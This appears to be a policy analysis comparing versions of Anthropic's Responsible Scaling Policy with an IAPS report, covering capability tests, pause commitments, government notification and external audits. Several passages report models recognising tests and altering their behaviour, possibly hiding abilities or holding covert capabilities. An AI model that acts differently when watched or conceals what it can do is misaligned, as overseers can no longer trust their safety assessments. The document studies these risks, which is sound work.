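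Under version 1.0, Anthropic would test its models every three months, to catch improvements from fine-tuning and new tools. It would also test after every fourfold rise in "effective compute", even during a training run. Effective compute is roughly the computing power a model would have needed to reach its performance if training techniques had not improved.

Anthropic also aimed for a sixfold safety buffer, meaning that a model would fail a test at one-sixth of the effective compute at which it became dangerous. If the danger point is 60 units, the model fails at 10. A model that passes at just under 10 units will face its next test at four times that compute, just under 40. It will then fail about 20 units short of the danger point, so training can continue safely during testing.

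The calculation holds only if the testers know where the danger point is and draw out the model's full capabilities. In the worst case, the model is at 40 units when Anthropic tests it, a factor of 1.5 below the danger point. If the testers have missed a technique worth more than a 1.5-fold increase in effective compute, the model may already be dangerous. IAPS called the monitoring during training "decently strong" and described both testing intervals, but did not examine the buffer.

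In October 2024, seven months after the IAPS report, Anthropic published a review of how well it had followed the policy in its first year. The company listed four shortfalls and judged that each posed minimal risk.

| Shortfall | Anthropic's explanation or response | Does it support IAPS's worry? |
|---|---|---|
| The latest tests finished three days late | The delay allowed better testing; the interval became six months | Only indirectly |
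| New autonomy tests replaced the placeholder tasks without a policy update | The old wording was ambiguous and the new tests were better | No |
| Some tests lacked basic techniques, such as chain-of-thought prompting or taking the best of several answers | The risk of a serious underestimate was low; Anthropic began tracking such gaps | Yes, directly |
| Tests in one field were not designed to establish the sixfold buffer | Existing methods could not predict the buffer confidently, so Anthropic relied on observation and rough predictions | Yes, in part |

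The missing techniques are the clearest confirmation. Chain-of-thought prompting was one of IAPS's examples, and researchers had known about it since 2022. Anthropic had promised to use close to its best methods and still left out this basic one, so tests elsewhere probably had similar gaps. The problem with the buffer is related, because the buffer was supposed to absorb errors and Anthropic did not know how large it was.

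The three-day delay is trivial in itself, but it shows that testing more often leaves the same staff less time to test thoroughly. Anthropic chose thoroughness, which seems reasonable if the extra time produces better tests, although six months is a long gap when models improve quickly. None of the four shortfalls concerned models hiding their abilities, but a compliance review could hardly have detected that.

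Version 2.0 addressed several of these weaknesses. Anthropic promised to test versions of its models without the safety training that could mask their abilities, and to allow for the tools and expertise a realistic attacker would have. It would also informally forecast how much test results might improve before the next round, which linked forecasts to tests more closely than in version 1.0. If Anthropic could not show that a model was far enough below a threshold, it would act as though the model had crossed it. This last rule is a good way to handle unreliable tests because it requires the company to be more cautious when results are uncertain.

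### Tests in 2026

On 10 February 2026, Anthropic announced that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed its threshold for automating entry-level AI research, but added that confidently ruling this out was "becoming increasingly difficult" and required judgements "more subjective than we would like". It therefore published a report on the model's sabotage risk without waiting for a finding that the model had crossed the threshold, so that less depended on a test result Anthropic no longer fully trusted.

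Six months later, the August 2026 Risk Report described a problem that IAPS had not discussed. According to Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns as Claude Models Show Early Signs* (2026), Anthropic had become less confident in its assessment of automated research because task-based tests had begun to "saturate". A test saturates when models pass nearly every task, so it can no longer measure how much more they could do.

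The problem of models behaving differently when tested has also become more pressing. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) lists among its limitations that models may recognise tests more often than the company believes, and that they may have stronger covert capabilities. According to Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Risk Report*, the company holds that test recognition only partially undermines its assessments of whether models are aligned. Mowshowitz thinks it could undermine them considerably, and much more if a model is dangerous. This is a good objection because a harmless model has little reason to behave better when it recognises a test, so finding that harmless models behave consistently is weak evidence about how a harmful one would behave.

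Newer models seem to recognise tests more often. Cheema (2026), in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, cites figures from Anthropic's automated behavioural audits. In 43% of the transcripts for Claude Mythos 5.2, the model's internal states indicated that it had treated the situation as a test and that this had influenced a choice it made, compared with between 32% and 36% for three earlier models. Cheema complains that Anthropic gave little or no indication of whether the influence made the model's behaviour better or worse, or by how much.

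*Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness* (Hsu and Arnesen, OpenAI, 2026) compared six models' behaviour in safety tests with their decisions in comparable real use. All six acted less safely in the tests. Telling a model that it was being tested made no significant difference, but telling it the test's purpose improved its performance, and giving it a false purpose worsened it. The results show that a test can make a model look more dangerous as well as less. They do not refute IAPS, because the tests measured whether models acted safely, not whether they concealed dangerous abilities.

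Anthropic said in a later system card that the misalignment risk rating was higher in August because uncertainty had grown after disclosures of incidents involving models' behaviour in cybersecurity tests. The Institute for Security and Technology's *What Anthropic's Mythos Preview Tells Us About AI Loss of Control Risk* argues that developers should now rely less on pre-release tests and more on gradual deployment, live monitoring and incident handling.

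### Monitoring after release

In 2024, IAPS wanted more monitoring of this kind. It wrote that Anthropic's controls after release "seem to be limited to automated detection" of attempts to cause harm, steal model weights or alter training runs. It approved of automated detection but suggested adding security operations centres, teams that watch for threats around the clock, at higher ASLs. It also recommended that people as well as software look for problems, and cited the EU AI Act's requirement for human oversight of high-risk systems.

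The finding was not quite fair. The list of things to detect comes from Anthropic's speculative sketch of ASL-4, and IAPS overlooked much of what Anthropic had actually promised for the lower levels. At ASL-2, Anthropic used software to identify harmful requests and responses, but it also gave users ways to report them and kept the option of restricting access. At ASL-3 it would:

- keep records of the model's inputs and outputs for at least 30 days
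- monitor its own staff's use of the model and respond promptly to alarms
- involve law enforcement or national security authorities in the most serious cases
- repair newly discovered weaknesses quickly, for example in half the time that someone would need to cause a catastrophe with them
- exchange information about vulnerabilities and incidents with other AI companies

If the three-monthly tests showed that Anthropic had underestimated a model already in use, it would stop supplying the model to new customers and check existing uses for serious risks.

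IAPS was still right that the policy lacked detail about staffing. Reporting channels and prompt responses require somebody to read the reports and answer the alarms, but Anthropic did not commit to who would do this or at what hours. A security operations centre would fill that gap. It would be most useful for threats that develop within hours, and less useful for slow misuse spread over many accounts, which requires patient investigation.

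Anthropic later moved partway towards the recommendation. In plans published in October 2024, which it described as non-binding, Anthropic proposed having a cheaper model scan conversations and pass suspicious ones to a more capable model, with human reviewers handling cases that required judgement. The plans did not specify round-the-clock staffing. Version 2.0 also required Anthropic to decide in advance what evidence would show that an ASL-3 system was operating within the accepted level of risk, and to review its performance regularly. This is a valuable addition because a company can monitor a system around the clock without having decided what would count as a failure.

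By 2026, Anthropic also had a threat intelligence team investigating misuse. Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence Report September 2026* (2026) describes cases from December 2025 to August 2026 and tries to measure how much AI increased the speed, scale and depth of what each group did. The cases include only misuse that Anthropic detected, but they provide evidence about real attackers, while tests before release can only simulate them.

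## Pausing, telling governments and outside checks

When a test shows that a model has reached a threshold, the company has to decide whether to pause and whom to tell. The last four practices in the IAPS comparison cover these decisions and how outsiders can check them.

### The promise to pause

The UK guidance suggests that companies proceed only with specific mitigations in place, and prepare to pause if these are not ready. In version 1.0, Anthropic committed to pause scaling or delay deployment "whenever our scaling ability outstrips our ability to comply" with the required safety procedures. If a test during training gave a warning, Anthropic would respond as follows:

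1. If the containment measures for the next ASL were ready, activate them and continue training.
2. If they were not ready, pause training and investigate whether the test was too cautious.
3. If the test was too cautious, design new tests and update the policy before resuming.
4. If the model really was close to the next ASL, wait until that level had a definition and its containment measures were in place.
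5. If the model had already passed the next ASL, lock down access to its weights at once and consider deleting them.

Anderson-Samways and colleagues wanted other companies to copy this commitment. They also liked that Anthropic had set targets as well as procedures, so it would have to keep reducing a risk until it met the target. Their example was the affirmative case for safety at ASL-4, which Anthropic had only sketched. The red-teaming rule for ASL-3 would have been a better example, because Anthropic could not deploy a model until experts had tried and failed to get seriously dangerous help from it. IAPS mainly objected that nobody could judge whether the safeguards against misuse were adequate without knowing what level and type of risk would trigger them.

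IAPS also praised Anthropic for planning ahead for a pause, since a company that has not prepared for the cost may be unwilling to start one. When it quoted Anthropic's procedural commitment on this, it left out the most concrete part, a promise to manage the company's "plans and finances" so that it could afford to pause.

One of the two additions IAPS suggested was to allow for emergency pauses in service level agreements, the contracts that guarantee customers a certain standard of service. Anthropic had already dealt with the easier case, a pause in training, by promising that its partners would keep their existing models. Contract terms would matter more if Anthropic had to withdraw a model already in use. The company promised to develop the ability to restrict access to ASL-3 models in an extreme emergency, but did not explain what it would owe customers who lost their service.

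The other suggestion was that companies coordinate their pauses. If one company's model passed a key threshold, others might need to hear about it and stop their own training runs to check. Otherwise, IAPS warned, customers might leave a company that had paused and go to a less responsible one. Anthropic had promised that at ASL-3 it would exchange information about incidents with other companies, but nobody had agreed to pause in response. Two years later, Anthropic said it was abandoning the promise because of a similar worry about competitors.

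### How the promise became conditional

Version 1.0 contained one exception to the promise to pause. If a "clearly bad actor", such as a rogue state, was scaling so recklessly that a global catastrophe was imminent, Anthropic might loosen its restrictions substantially after consulting governments. IAPS discussed this clause only as evidence about contact with governments, not as a limit on the promise to pause.

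Anthropic widened the exception in version 2.0 of the policy, released in October 2024. A footnote allowed Anthropic to lower its required safeguards if another developer passed, or was about to pass, a capability threshold without equivalent safeguards and so posed a serious risk to the world. Anthropic would then acknowledge the overall danger and press the US government to regulate. Its chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer could also approve interim safeguards that gave the same assurance as the full ones but were quicker to set up. If these proved inadequate, Anthropic would withdraw the model or delete its weights.

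Version 3.0 of the policy, in February 2026, dropped the promise to pause. Anthropic presented the change as a response to a collective action problem. It argued that the danger depends on what every developer does, so a careful company that paused alone would let the least careful ones set the pace and would lose its ability to do safety research. Anthropic acknowledged that this situation had not yet arisen.

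In its announcement of the new version, Anthropic added three more practical reasons:

- **Ambiguous tests.** Its models passed most of the quick tests for biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but the tests did not show that the risk was high either. Laboratory trials took so long that more powerful models were available before they finished.
- **Politics.** Governments had moved slowly on AI safety and now gave priority to competitiveness and growth.
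- **Feasibility.** The research organisation RAND judged that its highest security standard, SL5, was "currently not possible" and would probably need help from national security agencies.

Anthropic also dropped its own commitment to SL4, a lower standard meant to stop most state-backed theft of model weights, and made it a recommendation for the whole industry. The feasibility argument does not cover this change.

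Williams and Freund gave a mixed assessment in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, written for the Centre for the Governance of AI, a research organisation. They first reacted negatively because they thought the change made Anthropic more likely to deploy models with unacceptable risks. They became more positive after considering the alternatives. Anthropic could have paused and fallen behind, or kept the promise and used its escape clause, which would have given it a reason to understate how much risk it was adding. Williams and Freund preferred an open admission to either. They already doubted that Anthropic would ever pause, and they valued the new Risk Reports and safety roadmap.

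They also identified a change in the starting point. Anthropic used to start from strong future safeguards, which it could weaken if competitors did not keep up. It now starts from weaker ones, which it will strengthen if competitors do the same or if it has a clear lead. Evidence about competitors is often unclear, and in those cases the starting point determines how strong the safeguards are.

Critics complained that Anthropic had let people believe the promise was more binding than it was. Holden Karnofsky, who led the rewrite, partly conceded this in a personal post, *responsible scaling policy v3*. He wrote that it had been easy to get the impression that Anthropic was "binding ourselves to the mast", but that the policy had always included language about revising key commitments if other developers did not adopt similar ones. That describes version 2.0 fairly, but version 1.0 made an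 exception only for an extreme emergency. Anthropic's board could always change the policy, but the promise that IAPS praised in March 2024 was nearly unconditional as written.

Williams and Freund also objected that a pause would have been a credible sign that Anthropic thought the danger was serious, and might have pushed governments and competitors to act. Admitting to a high risk in a report while continuing to release models is unlikely to have the same effect. They worried that other companies would use the change as an excuse to weaken their own commitments.

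### What replaced it

Anthropic's remaining commitments to delay development are in Appendix A of version 3.4 and depend on what its competitors do. In the first two situations below, a "highly capable" model is one that has crossed the threshold for automated AI research.

| Situation | What Anthropic will do | Will it delay development? |
|---|---|---|
| It has a highly capable model, or soon will, and there is clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one | Require a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained | Yes, as needed, while it believes it has a significant lead |
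| There is strong evidence that every competitor that has such a model, or soon will, can argue strongly that catastrophic risk is contained | Match or exceed those competitors' overall reduction of risk | Yes, as needed, until it does so |
| There is strong evidence that a competitor has a significantly better safeguard, which Anthropic could match at similar or lower cost | Make a significant effort to match it | Not necessarily |

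The table leaves out the case where several companies are close together and at least one of them is careless. This situation worries Anthropic most, but it has not committed to delaying in that case, although it would "strongly consider" a pause. The commitments are also hard to enforce, because Anthropic itself judges whether the evidence about its competitors is clear enough.

On 30 November 2026, Anthropic chose to delay anyway, putting off pretraining of its next model, the main stage of building it, by at least six weeks to improve security and alignment. Amodei (2026), Anthropic's chief executive, announced the decision in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. He said that no incident had prompted it and that smaller-scale research would continue. Eadicicco (2026) reported in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* that the company had also paused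 the general release of new advanced models so that its safety and security measures could keep up.

Amodei still considers stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable", but wants companies to slow down enough to develop it safely. His essay proposes legislation that would include limits on how fast AI systems can improve themselves. Anthropic's six-week delay was short, but it counts against the view that the company would never accept the disadvantages of delaying alone. It does not replace the old promise to stop, because Anthropic delayed at its own discretion. Under version 1.0, outsiders could at least have asked whether the company had reached a point where it had promised to stop.

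### Telling governments

The UK guidance suggests that companies tell the relevant authorities when a model meets a risk threshold. IAPS found that version 1.0 of Anthropic's policy mentions sharing information with governments only once, in the emergency clause, and concluded that Anthropic would consult governments only about loosening its own restrictions.

IAPS was right that Anthropic had not committed to telling any government that a model had become dangerous. IAPS missed Anthropic's promise to involve law enforcement or national security authorities at ASL-3, but that promise concerned what users did with a model. Anthropic also promised to publish test results where possible, but only after deployment, when a government would have less time to prepare.

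IAPS wanted companies to share all risk assessments and test results above a certain threshold with the relevant agencies, and suggested using its proposed numerical limits for ASL-3 or ASL-4. Seven months later, in version 2.0 of its policy, Anthropic adopted something close to the ASL-3 threshold, promising to notify "a relevant U.S. Government entity" if a model needed stronger protection than ASL-2. It also expected to share test details with the US government if it kept training a model, or deployed it only in a limited way, without releasing it publicly. This was useful because the public would know least about such a model. But Anthropic did not promise to share every result, and neither provision required it to tell the UK government anything, although IAPS was applying UK guidance. The duty to notify should have applied by May 2025, when Anthropic activated ASL-3 safeguards.

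Version 3.4 has no equivalent notice. The closest provision applies to models that could help create new kinds of chemical or biological weapons. Anthropic plans to identify the most worrying ways this could happen, develop recommendations for early detection and response, and share them with policymakers. Officials can also read the public Risk Reports, but not the redacted parts. Anthropic did not explain in its announcement of version 3.0 why it removed the notice. One possible reason is that the law now imposes some similar requirements, and Anthropic addresses its legal duties in separate documents.

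California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to send the state's Office of Emergency Services, normally every three months, summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from using their models internally. They must also report critical safety incidents within 15 days, or within 24 hours if there is imminent danger of death or serious injury. In the EU, companies that sign the code of practice for general-purpose AI send safety and security reports on their most capable models to the European Commission's AI Office. The code is voluntary, but following it is one way to show compliance with the EU AI Act. Williams and Freund thought the information in Anthropic's Risk Reports was broadly consistent with expectations in California and under the EU code.

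Neither system quite matches the IAPS proposal. A company that crossed a dangerous capability threshold just after sending its summary to California might not have to mention it for almost three months, unless there was an incident. The EU AI Act requires a developer to notify the Commission within two weeks of a model reaching a set amount of training computation. The amount of computation is easier to verify than the level of risk, but it is a much poorer guide to what the model can do.

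IAPS later addressed what governments should do with such warnings. In *Coordinated Disclosure of Dual-Use Capabilities*, O'Brien, Ee and colleagues (2024) proposed a central coordinator that would collect evidence of dangerous capabilities from developers and others, then pass important reports to the agencies and companies best placed to prepare defences. This fills a gap in the March report, since a notice achieves little if the office that receives it cannot respond.

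### Three kinds of outside check

Outsiders can check whether a company's tests work, whether its results for a particular model are right, or whether it has followed its own policy. The UK guidance addresses the last of these, recommending mechanisms to give outsiders more confidence that companies carry out their policies "as intended". IAPS wanted companies to commit to outside scrutiny of their test methods and individual results by ASL-3, but did not propose a separate audit of compliance.

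IAPS correctly noted that Anthropic mentioned external audits of its tests only in the sketch of ASL-4. The policy already included mandatory external security reviews at ASL-2, and outside experts were helping to design the tests for misuse, which is different from confirming the results. IAPS thought that waiting until ASL-4 was too late, since an ASL-3 model would already substantially increase the risk of catastrophic misuse. It compared AI with aviation, where manufacturers inspect their suppliers and governments inspect the manufacturers, and blamed failures in that chain for the panel that blew out of an Alaska Airlines plane. The example is a good argument for inspection, though it also shows that inspectors can miss things.

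Anthropic has kept the compliance check it introduced in version 2.0. About once a year, it commissions a third party to review whether it followed the policy's main procedures, but "not substantive outcomes". For example, the reviewer can find that a Risk Report was late, but not that its conclusions were wrong.

Version 3.4 provides for a separate external review of the Risk Reports' reasoning, conclusions and redactions. The review mainly checks results and is mandatory only if a report covers a highly capable model and has redactions that prevent readers from properly assessing its conclusions. Anthropic's executives, its board or the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an outside body that receives Anthropic's safety reports, decide whether the redactions are that serious.

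As written, the policy requires outside review later than IAPS wanted. A model that needs ASL-3 safeguards because it could help people make biological weapons does not trigger a review unless it also crosses the threshold for automated AI research. Even Anthropic's announcement in November that it had met that threshold may not trigger one, because the announcement was based on expected future models. Reviewers also receive the report after the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer have approved it, and have 30 days to comment, so a review may come too late to affect a decision.

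Since Anthropic issued version 3.2 in April 2026, the Trust has had the power to request a review of any Risk Report, or part of one, even when the narrow trigger is not met. It can also approve the choice of reviewer. These reviews may be private, however, in which case the public learns nothing from them.

Anthropic has gone further than its policy requires. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, did a fairly light check for METR using only the internal version of the report. Anthropic could have vetoed publication, but made no redactions, and the reviewers did not change their conclusions. METR's November review of the section on automated research was the kind of check on results that IAPS wanted. METR had much more data for this review, and the right to disclose whether its findings depended on redacted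 information. According to Zinner, the public report put the acceleration in AI progress at "less than a factor of 2", while METR calculated from figures in the private version that it was 1.97. The public wording was accurate, but readers could not have known how close the figure was to the threshold.

METR now has a more permanent role. On 15 October, Anthropic announced that it had begun giving a METR team access similar to an employee's (*An update on independent evaluators*, 2026). Boero reported that the team had six members and that Anthropic could not veto their findings (*Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic*, 2026). Anthropic can still require certain sensitive findings to be redacted, according to EconoTimes (*Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools*, 2026). Amodei had proposed in September that resident evaluators should check whether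 companies kept their safety commitments, report incidents, and help assess both finished models and how companies train them. This would combine checks on results with checks on compliance, and evaluators who can see how staff run the tests could also judge the methods.

Before the arrangement began, Gyges (2026) argued in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that METR had too few staff, that it was too close to Anthropic, and that Anthropic could take away any authority it had. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works in a research centre that also hosts some of them. Anthropic's rules for external reviewers exclude people with financial interests in the company or with relatives, partners or housemates there, but not people with friends there. METR, under its earlier name, also advised Anthropic on version 1.0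 of the policy.

The most serious objection is that METR lacks authority over Anthropic. Amodei compared resident evaluators to the supervisors that regulators place in banks, but a bank cannot dismiss its regulator. METR can publish a warning, which may embarrass Anthropic into acting, but it cannot order the company to stop. METR's access is therefore more useful for finding out what is happening than for enforcing a promise.

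Other companies are making similar arrangements. In *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (November 2026), OpenAI announced agreements with Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. Each will work within an agreed scope and publish independently, although OpenAI can redact confidential information and request delays. Assessors with a limited scope can check particular methods and results, but they are less likely to notice if the company breaks a commitment outside that scope.

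The US government is also encouraging outside audits through the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a voluntary agreement that Anthropic and other companies signed in September. Reuters reported in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (December 2026) that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to hire outside auditors by 31 December. The minimum standards for the companies' internal controls are due by 31 January 2027. If the auditors examine those controls, they will mainly be checking compliance, but they may have no common standard to apply for the first few weeks.
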